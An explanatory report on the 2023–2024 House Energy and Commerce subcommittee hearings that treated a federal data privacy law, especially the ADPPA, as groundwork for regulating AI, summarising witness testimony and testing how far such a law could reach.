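# AI Hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce, 2023–2024

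## What were these hearings, and why did they start from data privacy?

In 2023 and 2024, the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce of the United States House Committee on Energy and Commerce held several hearings that dealt wholly or partly with artificial intelligence. Its main AI hearing, "Safeguarding Data and Innovation: Building the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence", took place on 18 October 2023. The foundation the subcommittee's leaders had in mind was a general data privacy law, which the United States lacked. They favored a privacy-first approach, in which Congress would pass such a law before legislating on AI, or as the basis for doing so.

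A House subcommittee has little power of its own. Its members can call witnesses to hearings, which change no law, and they can hold markups, where they amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full committee. If the full committee approves the bill, it still has to pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president. At a hearing, witnesses submit written testimony, speak for five minutes each and take questions from members, who also get five minutes each and spend a good part of it on their own speeches.

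This subcommittee handled consumer protection, including data privacy, vehicle safety and oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Other committees handled military AI, copyright and most research funding. The FTC had weak tools for protecting personal data. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on its privacy bill, explained that the agency could act if it proved substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, or if a company broke its own promises about data. No federal rule required companies to make such promises, and the FTC could seldom fine a first offender.

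Republicans held the House majority, so they chaired the committee and its subcommittees. Gus Bilirakis of Florida led the subcommittee, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, who had chaired it in the previous Congress, was its ranking member, the senior Democrat. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington chaired the full committee, with Frank Pallone of New Jersey as ranking member. The four had jointly introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) in June 2022. The hearings started from data privacy largely because, when AI became an urgent subject a few months later, these members already had a bill that included a section on algorithms and had won votes from both parties.

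### The privacy bill of 2022

The ADPPA centred on data minimization. Under section 101, a company could collect, use or transfer personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 permissible purposes. These included billing, fraud prevention, product recalls, peer-reviewed research and, unless the person opted out, targeted advertising. Any other use was unlawful, even if the user had agreed to it. This broke with notice and consent, the practice of telling users how a company will use their data and treating their agreement as permission.

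None of the 17 purposes mentioned training an AI model. The closest allowed a company to develop or improve a product using data it had already lawfully collected for that product. The bill also excluded some data, including information on websites open to the public and most of what employers hold on staff and job applicants.

Section 207, on algorithms, prohibited companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, with an exception for firms testing their own systems for bias. It also required "large data holders" to assess each year the harms their algorithms could cause and the steps taken to reduce them, but only where the algorithms posed a consequential risk of harm. Large data holders were companies with at least $250 million in revenue that handled the data of more than five million people or devices and the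 sensitive data of more than 200,000. Their written assessments had to describe the algorithm's purpose, design, outputs and training data, and the company's precautions against harm in areas such as housing, employment, credit and healthcare. The assessments went to the FTC, and to Congress on request. Other developers only had to evaluate an algorithm's design and inputs before releasing it, if they had built it to help make consequential decisions about people.

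The bill's definition of an algorithm covered machine learning and other AI techniques that use personal data to make decisions or help people make them. Its examples were deciding who gets a product or service, and ranking or recommending what a person sees. The committee approved this text four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the drafters were evidently thinking of loan screening and social media feeds.

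The bill would have given individuals rights to see, correct, delete and export their data, and to object to its transfer to third parties. The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced it, and two years after it took effect, individuals could also have sued companies for violations through a private right of action. Section 403 limited these suits to a list of provisions that included the ban on discrimination but left out section 101 and the algorithm assessments. For example, someone whose supermarket collected far more ordinary data than it needed could not have sued under section 101 and would have had to rely on a regulator to act.

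The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), written by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, identified private lawsuits and preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) as the two issues that had held up earlier bills. The ADPPA allowed private lawsuits. It displaced the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia but spared sixteen categories of state law, including civil rights statutes. California's attorney general and nine other state attorneys general objected that the bill set a maximum for privacy rights when it should have set a minimum. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of "major enforcement holes".

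The full committee approved the bill on 20 July 2022. Some accounts give the vote as 50–2, but the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022), records it as 53–2. Of the committee's 58 members, 29 Democrats and 24 Republicans voted yes, two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voted no, and three members did not vote. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) lists no floor vote, and its action history ends on 30 December 2022, when the bill reached the House calendar. The bill expired when that Congress ended four days later.

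### The hearings

Six hearings of the subcommittee in the next Congress bore on AI:

- **1 February 2023:** "Economic Danger Zone: How America Competes to Win the Future Versus China".
- **1 March 2023:** a hearing on a national privacy standard, under a title that began "Promoting U.S. Innovation and Individual Liberty".
- **27 April 2023:** a further hearing on a national privacy standard.
- **26 July 2023:** "Self-Driving Vehicle Legislative Framework: Enhancing Safety, Improving Lives and Mobility, and Beating China".
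- **18 October 2023:** "Safeguarding Data and Innovation", the only one of the six about AI as such.
- **17 April 2024:** a hearing on privacy legislation, ten days after Rodgers and Cantwell released the draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), built on the ADPPA.

In February members mostly spoke of AI as a race China might win. In the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Economic Danger Zone* (2023), Bilirakis warned that the Chinese Communist Party had invested heavily in AI and now meant to set the world's technical standards. Rodgers named AI, self-driving cars and smart devices as the technologies at stake, and said that Congress "should start by passing comprehensive privacy and data security protections". Two witnesses gave reasons for starting with privacy. Brandon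 Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that a company that collects less data leaves less for a foreign government to take. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, argued that without a privacy law of its own, the United States was leaving Europe and China to set the global rules. Tim Walberg, the subcommittee's vice chair, connected Pugh's point to AI, saying that China was using American customer data to improve its AI. He named TikTok and data scraping as ways China got the data, but neither he nor Pugh, who replied to him, said how much it had helped.

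The same hearing brought out the main difficulty with the privacy-first approach. Schakowsky asked Sacks about data minimization. Sacks, who disclaimed expertise in privacy law, replied that a flashlight app probably doesn't need anyone's location, but that AI depends on having good data and a lot of it, so too strict a rule would hold American firms back. Sacks thought the question of where to draw the line "very much merits deeper discussion". Pugh agreed that the rule should not deprive technology of data and pointed to the ADPPA's own wording, "necessary and proportionate". I doubt that wording would have helped anyone building a model much, since the bill left it to the FTC to issue guidance on what it meant.

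The March hearing was the second in what Bilirakis described as a series of three on privacy. In the third, on 23 March, TikTok's chief executive appeared before the full committee. Rodgers linked privacy to AI in her opening statement at the second hearing, saying that companies had to collect personal information responsibly "so artificial intelligence is developed with our values" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Promoting U.S. Innovation and Individual Liberty Through a National Standard*, 2023).

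The fullest treatment of AI before October came from Alexandra Reeve Givens, one of that day's three witnesses and the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Most of *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023) is a case against notice and consent. Givens cited an academic estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encountered. Even someone who read them all could only accept the terms or go without the service. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal profiles, were offering lists such as "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States". Advertisers blocked from selecting people by race or religion could still use a zip code or the pages a person had liked as a proxy for either.

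The argument about stand-ins also applies to AI, which Givens discussed on the last of thirteen pages. Companies were using AI systems in hiring, lending and tenant screening, and Givens saw two ways these could go wrong. A system may judge people on factors irrelevant to the decision, which produces hidden errors. Or it may infer something close to race, gender or disability from other data and so reproduce discrimination. Givens called the ADPPA "a meaningful step in the right direction" because it would show the public, regulators and legislators how large companies' algorithms worked. The approved text supports this better for regulators than for the public, because under it a company "may" publish a summary of its assessment but doesn't have to. The bill also excluded job applicants' data, so much of an employer's own screening in hiring, Givens's first example, would have fallen outside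 it.

At the self-driving hearing, by contrast, the subcommittee considered rules for an AI product itself without waiting for a privacy law. It discussed two draft bills, one from Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and one from Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. The official notice, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairs Rodgers and Bilirakis Announce Subcommittee Legislative Hearing* (2023), dates the hearing to Wednesday 26 July, though the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Subcommittee Looks at Reviving AV Legislation* (2023) gives 28 July. The witnesses were Mark Riccobono of the National Federation of the Blind, John Bozzella of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Shapiro wanted Congress to raise the limit of 2,500 vehicles on exemptions from federal safety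 standards. Three of the four witnesses supported preempting state and local rules. Koopman pointed out that preemption could eliminate New York City's requirement that companies follow an industry standard for safe road testing. In February an industry witness had told the subcommittee without qualification that autonomous vehicles were safer than human drivers, but Koopman said it was too soon to tell whether they caused fewer deaths. Rodgers raised AI in connection with China. According to Transport Topics' *House Transportation Leaders Tout Self-Driving Technology*, she hoped that American self-driving cars would keep China from controlling the AI and machine learning behind them. In January 2026, WardsAuto reported that Dingell and Latta were still at the draft stage.

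The October hearing, at which the witnesses argued for a privacy law as groundwork for AI, also opened a committee-wide series on AI. Other subcommittees held later hearings on energy, communications and health care, and the full committee held one on 13 December 2023. These hearings were mainly about how AI would affect particular industries, while Bilirakis's subcommittee was responsible for the privacy bill. Pallone still brought the privacy-first approach into the wider series, where he called privacy legislation the "bedrock" of any regulation of AI.

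## Why did the October 2023 witnesses want a privacy law?

When the subcommittee met on 18 October 2023, the House had been without a Speaker for two weeks and its legislative work had stopped. A floor vote on a new Speaker interrupted the hearing, according to *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, a news report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pallone called it "day 16" of the paralysis, blamed the Republicans and doubted that Congress could accomplish much until it ended. The leaders of both parties still opened the hearing by calling for a national privacy law.

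Privacy World's *Congress Growing Focus on AI Policy* (2023) quotes Rodgers calling data "the lifeblood of artificial intelligence" and a national privacy standard the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future". Rodgers reasoned that because AI depends on data, legislators should first consider how companies collect it, what they plan to use it for and whether they keep it secure.

Bilirakis made a similar argument about training. According to the news site MeriTalk, he said that every application, from autofilled text messages to generated images, depended on "properly permissioned information" to train the model. He said that without rules on collecting, storing and transferring data, bad actors might get access to Americans' most sensitive information. He also thought a privacy law would help the United States lead the world in AI. The phrase "properly permissioned" is closer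 to notice and consent than to the ADPPA.

Pallone called notice and consent "wholly insufficient". In remarks that the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats published as *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation* (2023), he argued that many AI systems learned from data that large technology companies had gathered on everyone, and that no national rule limited what companies could collect, sell or use for training. He said this had already harmed people. Fraudsters had imitated the voices of friends and relatives to get money, chatbots had leaked medical records, and AI systems had discriminated against women applying for jobs and people of color looking for housing. He wanted a law with data minimization and rules on algorithms, and he wanted developers to test their models for such risks before deploying them.

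Schakowsky wanted Congress to go back to the 2022 bill, the ADPPA, "right away" and add AI to it. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that 13 states had adopted privacy laws in the last year, but 13 was the total number of states that had ever adopted one. Five of them already had their laws when the committee voted on the ADPPA in July 2022. The other eight adopted theirs later, which still supports her point that the states were moving ahead without Congress.

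The software industry group BSA's announcement, *CEO Victoria Espinel Testifies at House Energy and Commerce on Safeguarding Data*, described the hearing as being about large language models and how "increasing user control over their data" could ease concerns about the models. Several of the five witnesses thought user control would not be enough.

### Privacy law as AI law

Amba Kak directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, and testified for herself and a colleague, Sarah Myers West. Kak and Myers West argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". They reasoned that AI developers mainly need data, computing power and labor, so a law that restricts any of these also restricts the systems that depend on it, even if the law doesn't mention AI. Kak told The Hill that people caught up in the hype assumed they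 had "a blank slate", and that discarding years of regulation to start again would mostly serve the largest companies. She and Myers West wrote in their testimony that starting again would cause delay and let those companies influence the new rules.

Italy was their main example of a privacy law at work. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT over concerns that OpenAI had collected and stored personal data unlawfully. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had explained more about how it used data and given users some ways to opt out, including a setting that kept their conversations out of training. Regulators in Japan, Switzerland and Spain also issued notices. American regulators had no comparable law to use. The episode shows that a regulator with a privacy law can act within months of a product's release. But Italy obtained largely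 better notice and more choice, which Kak thought inadequate as a basis for regulation.

Kak and Myers West cited an American example, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans and other biometric data. Clearview AI had built a facial recognition system from photographs people had put online, and claimed to hold more than 10 billion faceprints. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview accepted a permanent ban on making its database available to most businesses and other private actors. A state rule on data collection had therefore changed what an AI company could sell. But a footnote in the testimony notes that police outside Illinois could keep using the system, and police in Illinois could use it after five years.

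The Illinois law also depends on consent. The closest precedent Kak and Myers West offered for data minimization was the FTC's case against Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and used them to improve its algorithm. Amazon had to pay a fine, and they thought the case applied purpose limitation, the principle that a company should use data only for purposes related to the reason it collected them. But the government brought the case under a children's privacy law, and the United States had no general equivalent for adults.

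The witnesses preferred data minimization to consent partly because consent means little when people can hardly refuse, as when an employer uses monitoring software. The ADPPA would have done little about this because it excluded most employee data. Like Pugh in February, the witnesses also saw minimization as a security measure, and they noted that the Taliban had obtained biometric records of Afghan citizens from American-managed databases.

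They valued individual rights as a complement to this. Under California's privacy law, Walmart had reported 55,351 requests to stop selling personal data and 2,542 to delete it. These are small numbers for a retailer of that size, so a law that relied on individuals to act would probably leave most customers' data unaffected.

Kak and Myers West also counted the ADPPA's ban on discriminatory uses of data as AI regulation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), whose head had testified in March, gave an example in a letter to the committee's leaders the day before the hearing. CDT's *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing on Safeguarding Data* (2023) recounts how Xerox once found that employees who lived far from the office were more likely to quit. Xerox then realized that those with long commutes tended to come from poorer neighborhoods, and decided not to screen applicants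 by commuting time. If a hiring system learned the same pattern from people's addresses, someone would have to notice it and decide not to use it.

Kak's last argument was about market power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon dominated the computing power that large models require, and they collected data directly from the people using their services, while other firms mostly had to get it through third parties. Good data can make a small model outperform a larger one. The open web was becoming a poorer source of data because Reddit, Stack Overflow and X had begun to restrict free use of theirs. OpenAI had reportedly trained models on data from YouTube, and Kak and Myers West pointed out that Google, which owns YouTube, could use data from it, Gmail and Google Drive. They concluded that limiting the reuse of customers' data for training would protect competition as well as privacy. This part of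 the testimony is more about what the companies could do with their data than what they had done. The ADPPA might also have left much of their advantage in place, since it permitted companies to use data to improve their products.

### What Congress could pass soonest

Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC from 2009 to 2013, spoke in a personal capacity and disclosed investments in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company. Kak stressed how much existing kinds of law could do, but Leibowitz (2023), in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*, stressed the gaps in American law. The FTC can act only against practices "in or affecting commerce". It could probably have acted against a company that had recently used an AI-generated Tom Hanks to advertise a dental plan, but a deceptive deepfake that sells nothing may not count as commerce. Copyright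 and product liability law might cover some harms, but the courts would take time to work out how. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a framework for managing AI risks, but it could only issue guidance.

Leibowitz's reason for addressing these gaps with a privacy law rather than an AI law was timing. On the best approach to regulating AI, he wrote, "I doubt we know that yet". The European Union was sorting systems by risk, some American states were regulating particular sectors, and a comprehensive federal AI law might be several years away. A privacy law was within reach because the committee had jurisdiction over the subject and had already approved a bill, the ADPPA, that included rules on algorithms. Leibowitz counted three of the White House's five published AI principles as core parts of the ADPPA: data privacy, safe and effective systems, and protection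 from algorithmic discrimination.

The argument for a privacy law is strongest for harms that begin with data collection. Leibowitz thought companies could use AI so harmfully because people had little control over their personal data. That explanation fits profiling and tracking better than it fits noncommercial deepfakes. Someone can make a deepfake of a politician from footage on public websites, and the ADPPA did not cover that footage.

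### When people do not know, or never agreed

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, had earlier run a 500-person engineering team at Twitter and then Uber's self-driving car program. He argued from this experience in *Testimony of Raffi Krikorian* (2023) that notice and consent "are failing us".

The main example was the "Twitter button", which Twitter built while Krikorian worked there. Publishers put it on their pages so that readers could share a link with a click. Most readers didn't understand that Twitter received a notice whenever they visited a page with the button. As more sites installed it, Twitter saw more of each user's browsing history and could work out their interests from it. Twitter could use these interests in its algorithms and sell advertisers access to them.

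Krikorian thought Twitter had acted admirably, discussing internally how to keep users' trust, but it was still very hard to get meaningful consent without making the product horrible to use. Europe's cookie banners had not solved the problem either. Krikorian cited evidence that many people dislike them and that they have little effect on what people do.

Machine learning makes it even harder to explain honestly to customers how their data will be used, because it finds patterns that no person would think to look for. Target identified expectant parents by combining their purchases with demographic data. Amazon knows which books a customer has looked at and how long they spent on each page of their Kindle. Krikorian wrote that so many data points go into a system that it is nearly impossible to trace how any one of them affects a decision. Unless a company can trace those effects, it can't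 tell its customers much about what they are agreeing to.

Some devices and software also record people who never had the chance to agree. The owner of an Alexa device may have accepted Amazon's terms, but a guest in the house almost certainly hasn't. Self-driving cars record pedestrians and other drivers, and a fleet that captured every license plate could track people to shops and other people's homes. Krikorian also described "sousveillance", in which ordinary people record one another. Rewind, a program that makes everything on a user's screen searchable, silently recorded every video call the user joined. Krikorian expected the hearing to provide enough audio for someone to copy his voice convincingly.

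This is a good case against treating consent as sufficient. But Krikorian mostly proposed ways to repair consent: better education about data, clearer explanations, access to the full history of one's data, and a way to use apps without personalization, even at a higher price. These would do little for the guest or the pedestrian. Perhaps for this reason, Krikorian treated the ADPPA as a "floor" for further rules and asked for legislation that Congress could update quickly as new problems appeared.

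### Voices and faces as personal data

Clark Gregg, an actor, spoke as a member of SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists. He argued that privacy law should protect voice prints, facial maps and even a person's gait as biometric data. AI models take in recordings of performers from the internet, some posted legally and some not, and can reproduce a performer's voice or likeness without consent or payment. Gregg considered this both a violation of privacy and unfair competition for work.

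Gregg then extended the argument from actors to everyone with a voice or image online. He said criminals had used stolen voices to defraud "grandmothers and corporate executives alike". As more companies rely on biometrics to verify identity, a copied voice becomes more useful to a thief. Gregg said someone had recently sent him a lifelike fake of himself in what he called "acrobatic pornography". The Hill reported his warning that the same technique could put words in the mouth of the president or the Speaker.

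A privacy law could settle several of the questions Gregg listed, such as who has access to a recording of someone's voice, how securely they store it and what happens to it after a contract ends. It would not ordinarily make a studio pay for a digital copy of an actor. Gregg seems to have recognized this, because he asked for intellectual property protection and for further action against the misuse of creators' identities. Of the five witnesses, he gave the clearest account of a harm that people outside politics could recognize, but much of what he asked for fell outside privacy law, and a different committee handled copyright.

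### Trust and adoption

Victoria Espinel ran BSA, whose members, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday, sell software to other businesses. The other witnesses mostly wanted to protect people from companies, but Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, argued that a privacy law would benefit companies too. AI sometimes needs personal data, she argued, and customers will not readily adopt it unless they trust developers to handle that data responsibly. Clear national rules would build this trust, so more businesses would use AI and the economy would grow. She also argued that the United States would have more say over global rules if it had its own.

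Espinel wanted a privacy law that would give people rights to see, correct and delete their data, impose duties on companies, and have the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it consistently. She supported letting the FTC fine companies for a first offense. BSA's members already faced privacy laws in 13 states and many other countries. A national standard would presumably simplify their work, so they had a reason to support one even if it did nothing for trust.

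Espinel cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. She also predicted that countries with clear privacy safeguards and rules for responsible AI would see the greatest growth, but gave no evidence comparing countries with and without them. A privacy law would hardly affect some of her examples, because they have little to do with personal data. One carmaker used generative AI to design a seat bracket that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger, and researchers were using AI to forecast weather two to six weeks ahead. The case for a privacy law is more convincing in her example of a pharmacy chain that used AI to help its pharmacists give patients personalized advice, because those patients could lose their privacy.

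### What the five agreed on, and which risks they discussed

All five witnesses wanted federal protection for personal data. They agreed that people should have more say over what companies do with it and that companies should have duties, though they named different ones. According to IAPP, all five supported the ADPPA's objectives. In their written testimony, four praised the bill by name, while Gregg referred only to "this bill" and to the committee's work on privacy.

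The witnesses did not all agree that Congress had to finish a privacy law before starting on AI. MeriTalk reported such a consensus, but Leibowitz wrote that Congress "can and should" work on both at once, and Espinel urged it not to wait to pass rules for high-risk AI. Members and witnesses also discussed impact assessments and watermarks for AI-generated content, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023).

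The written testimony is mainly about harms that people were already suffering or could easily foresee: surveillance, leaks and theft of data, discrimination, fraud, impersonation, disinformation and the power of a few large companies. National security comes up in connection with stolen data and faked identities. Espinel mentioned cyberattacks and physical harm in a single sentence, saying that nobody should use AI for them. None of the five witnesses discussed AI that escapes human control or pursues goals its developers did not intend, or the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They also did not discuss mass unemployment, though Gregg warned of the "dehumanization of the workforce".

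The witnesses left out these risks largely because of the hearing's subject, and the omissions don't show that they thought the risks small. At least one witness, though, preferred to focus on the present. According to IAPP, Kak acknowledged at the hearing that "we don't know where AI is going to go" but said "we absolutely do know what harms they're already causing".

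## Could a privacy law do the work of an AI law?

Of the five October witnesses, Kak had the most confidence in existing kinds of law. Kak and Myers West wrote that the United States already had many of the tools it needed to regulate AI, including consumer protection and competition law. They wanted Congress to strengthen these tools first, above all by passing a privacy law, and only then "explore whether new approaches" were necessary for unforeseen harms or particular industries. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, IAPP's article on the hearing, that Kak thought the ADPPA and regulators' existing powers could give people adequate baseline protection without a separate AI law.

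Leibowitz also put privacy first, but he called existing laws "not an adequate match" for the misuse of AI and expected that Congress would eventually need to pass a comprehensive AI law. Limits on personal data would do little to prevent one of the harms he listed, the confident false statements that generative models produce.

In its letter to the committee, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) similarly called a privacy law the "first step" against AI-related harms, and most of its examples are harms that such a law could reduce. An AI system might detect that someone is researching weight loss and show them advertisements for harmful drugs or extreme diets. Criminals might use generative AI to cheaply write personalized emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. Both tactics work better with more information about the target, so a law that limited the trade in personal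 data would make them harder.

Espinel wanted both laws at once. In her opening statement, which BSA published in part, she said the country needed a privacy law and a law for companies "developing and using high-risk AI systems". By high-risk AI she meant systems that determine whether a person is eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public places. Espinel proposed that companies with such systems should have to do the following:

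- run a risk management program, with policies and staff for finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life;
- carry out an impact assessment every year;
- certify publicly that they had done both.

She would have divided the work between developers and deployers. A company that builds a loan-screening system knows the system's training data and limitations. The bank that uses it knows whether a human reviews the decisions and whether customers complain.

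Much of this resembled section 207 of the ADPPA, and Espinel presented it as an improvement on that section. Her version would have covered more employers, because the ADPPA excluded most data on job applicants and she proposed no minimum company size. But the FTC would have received less information. The ADPPA would have required companies to send the agency each assessment within 30 days of finishing it, while Espinel's proposal would have had them certify that they had complied and let the FTC review the assessments as part of an investigation.

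The AI law Espinel described also wouldn't have covered most of what people use ChatGPT for, since a chatbot that answers questions doesn't usually determine anyone's eligibility for anything. The choice before the subcommittee was narrower than it sounded, because neither that law nor the ADPPA would have set general rules for what a chatbot tells people.

### A shopping app trains a chatbot

The bill the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in 2022 shows more exactly what a privacy law could do. Suppose a large shopping app builds a chatbot that recommends products and trains it on customers' purchase histories and on posts from public websites.

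The app could keep purchase histories to deliver orders and handle returns. To train a chatbot on them, it would need another permissible purpose. The obvious one let companies "develop, maintain, repair, or enhance" a product using data they had already collected for it. A chatbot that helped customers find things in the app would probably qualify. A general chatbot that the company licensed to other retailers probably would not, because customers had provided their data to shop in the app. Even for its own chatbot, the company could use only data that was reasonably necessary and proportionate, so it might have to explain why it needed ten years of purchases or customers' home addresses.

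The strongest protection in this example was the stricter rule for sensitive data, which included anything that reveals a person's health. The app could train on purchases of pregnancy tests or diabetes supplies only if this was "strictly necessary" for the purpose, and a chatbot can learn to recommend shoes without that data. The bill also treated inferences about a person as personal data, so the app would have had trouble justifying guesses like Target's about which customers were pregnant.

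The company could avoid these limits by removing anything that linked the purchases to a person or device. It would have to take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from re-identifying the customers, publicly promise not to re-identify them itself, and bind anyone who received the data to the same terms. Deleting names would not be enough, since a long list of purchases can be distinctive enough to identify a customer. If the company met these requirements properly, the risk to privacy would be much lower.

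If the app hired an AI developer to build the chatbot, the developer could use the histories only for that job. If the developer also used them to train its own models, the bill would treat it as a company deciding for itself how to use the data, and it would need its own permissible purpose.

The bill excluded posts on public websites, even if people had to pay or log in to see them, unless the writer had restricted the audience. The app's developer could therefore copy years of reviews and forum posts, many with names attached, without showing a need for them. The writers would have no right under the bill to see or delete the copies.

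The bill still protected face maps, voice prints, and inferences from several public sources that revealed something sensitive, such as an illness. It also protected public information that a company had "combined with covered data". If the app matched a forum post to a customer's account, it would clearly have combined the two. The bill did not specify whether putting posts and purchase histories into the same training set was enough. If it was, the law would have covered the app's scraped posts but not a developer that trained only on scraped posts.

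This gap matters because so much training data is public. CDT's letter listed public data as one source, along with data that developers buy and data they collect from their own users. CDT claimed only that data minimization could help with "some of the privacy harms" of training, which seems about right.

If a customer later asked the app to delete their data, it would have to delete the purchase records, but it could refuse any part of the request that was impracticable or "prohibitively costly" to carry out. The bill didn't mention trained models, and retraining a large model to remove one person's purchases would be an obvious candidate for that exception. Leibowitz had complained that AI made it very difficult for people to find and delete information about themselves, and the ADPPA might not have made it much easier.

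Once the chatbot is in use, the bill would apply to some of its behavior. The chatbot could violate the ban on discrimination if it used personal data to steer Black customers toward worse products, or a ban on deceptive marketing if it made false claims about a product. It's less clear whether the bill would apply if it recommended whatever earned the app the highest commission. The first part of the ADPPA was headed "Duty of Loyalty", but its duties were mainly about data and pricing. In August 2026 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, published *Designing Loyalty*, a brief that proposes a duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. The proposal gives some support to Kak's view that ideas from privacy law can be extended to AI, though doing so would still require writing a new duty.

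Other harms involve no personal data. The chatbot might tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, or help someone write code for a cyberattack. The AI-designed seat bracket that Espinel praised could break in a crash. Even a strict privacy law would do almost nothing about these harms. Deepfakes may use a great deal of personal data, but the ADPPA required only that the Secretary of Commerce report on them annually. Kak could answer that consumer protection law should deal with such harms, but Leibowitz, who had run the agency that enforces much of that law, thought the agency's powers were insufficient.

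### Does AI need the data that a privacy law would withhold?

Krikorian wrote that data minimization "may be in direct conflict" with AI's demand for more data. If a company can't predict which patterns its system will find, it can't easily say in advance which data it needs. He said Britain's National Health Service could detect and treat diseases differently because it held records on so many patients over so many years. A strict minimization rule could hinder such work, although the ADPPA allowed peer-reviewed research in the public interest.

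Kak and Myers West wanted the rule to restrict AI companies. They argued that companies collected data indiscriminately because it was profitable, and that large AI models would make it more profitable. They therefore asked for limits on reusing customers' data to train AI, partly to protect competition. They cited the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from using personal data from one service in another without the user's explicit consent.

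The ADPPA, which they held up as a strong baseline, was looser than this, because a company with one enormous product could justify many uses of data as improving that product. Krikorian and Kak also said little about how much worse a model would be if its developer had to leave out customer data. Without such evidence, it's hard to tell whether the conflict Krikorian described would deprive the public of useful products or mainly reduce companies' advertising revenue.

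Espinel objected more specifically to the ADPPA's list of permissible purposes, which she thought was incomplete and too rigid to accommodate purposes that nobody had yet foreseen. She said it left out, for example, research that customers had opted into and testing for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral system puts one group at a disadvantage.

She was right that the bill was unclear about bias testing. Section 207 exempted such testing from the ban on discrimination, but section 101 didn't list it as a permissible purpose. To find out whether a system treats Black and white customers differently, a company usually needs to know or estimate their race, which the bill counted as sensitive data. The company could argue that testing improved its product, but that purpose covered only data it already held. Asking customers to volunteer their race might not have solved the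 problem either, because a person's agreement did not make a use lawful under the bill.

Congress could have fixed this by adding bias testing to the list. Espinel's broader request for flexibility to cover future purposes is riskier, because the list made the bill strict. She acknowledged the risk and asked the committee to avoid an exception that "undermines the bill's safeguards", but she didn't suggest wording that would prevent this.

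The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made a broader version of the argument the following month. Quaadman (2023), an executive vice president there, warned the committee's leaders that limits on data collection "could have profound consequences" for keeping AI outputs lawful and non-discriminatory. To show that others shared this worry, he quoted a Stanford HAI policy brief saying that data minimization can conflict with fairness.

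The brief does say that, but about a narrower problem. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is about federal agencies, which have had to minimize the data they collect since the Privacy Act of 1974. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programs served different groups fairly. Of the 25 agencies that filed plans, 21 described a lack of demographic data as a substantial barrier. Thirteen had only partial or generic ideas for addressing it. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture guessed people's race from their appearance when it had no record of it.

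This is good evidence that an organization can know too little about people to notice that it is treating them unfairly. It doesn't show that AI developers need more personal data for training, because Gupta and colleagues were writing about data for checking programs. Privacy rules also caused only part of the trouble. Agencies had outdated computer systems and a slow approval process for changing their forms, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, forbade collecting race and ethnicity for many farm and small business loans.

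Their remedy was also far from the Chamber's position. They wanted to keep the core principles of the Privacy Act, let agencies link records to look for bias, and separate the people who do this work from those who run the program. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could receive census data that the Internal Revenue Service's auditors never saw. They argued that using such data could satisfy data minimization, because an agency needs it to serve people fairly. They expected companies to face similar problems but had not studied any. Many privacy frameworks already make an exception for bias testing, as IAPP has pointed out, though some do not. The Chamber's source therefore supports Espinel's narrow request much better than it supports the Chamber's general warning.

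### Who should check AI systems?

LaCasse reported that Schakowsky asked Espinel and Kak at the hearing how impact assessments should be certified. Schakowsky supported a separate bill on the subject, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and was glad that the ADPPA included many of its provisions.

Espinel said that business software companies were already assessing their systems at every step of development and using red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. She supported a legal duty to assess high-risk AI but did not think outside auditors had to carry out the assessments. She said there was "no accredited body" for such audits and no agreed standard for conducting them. She compared an impact assessment to a report card, saying that if it showed problems, the company could take steps to address them.

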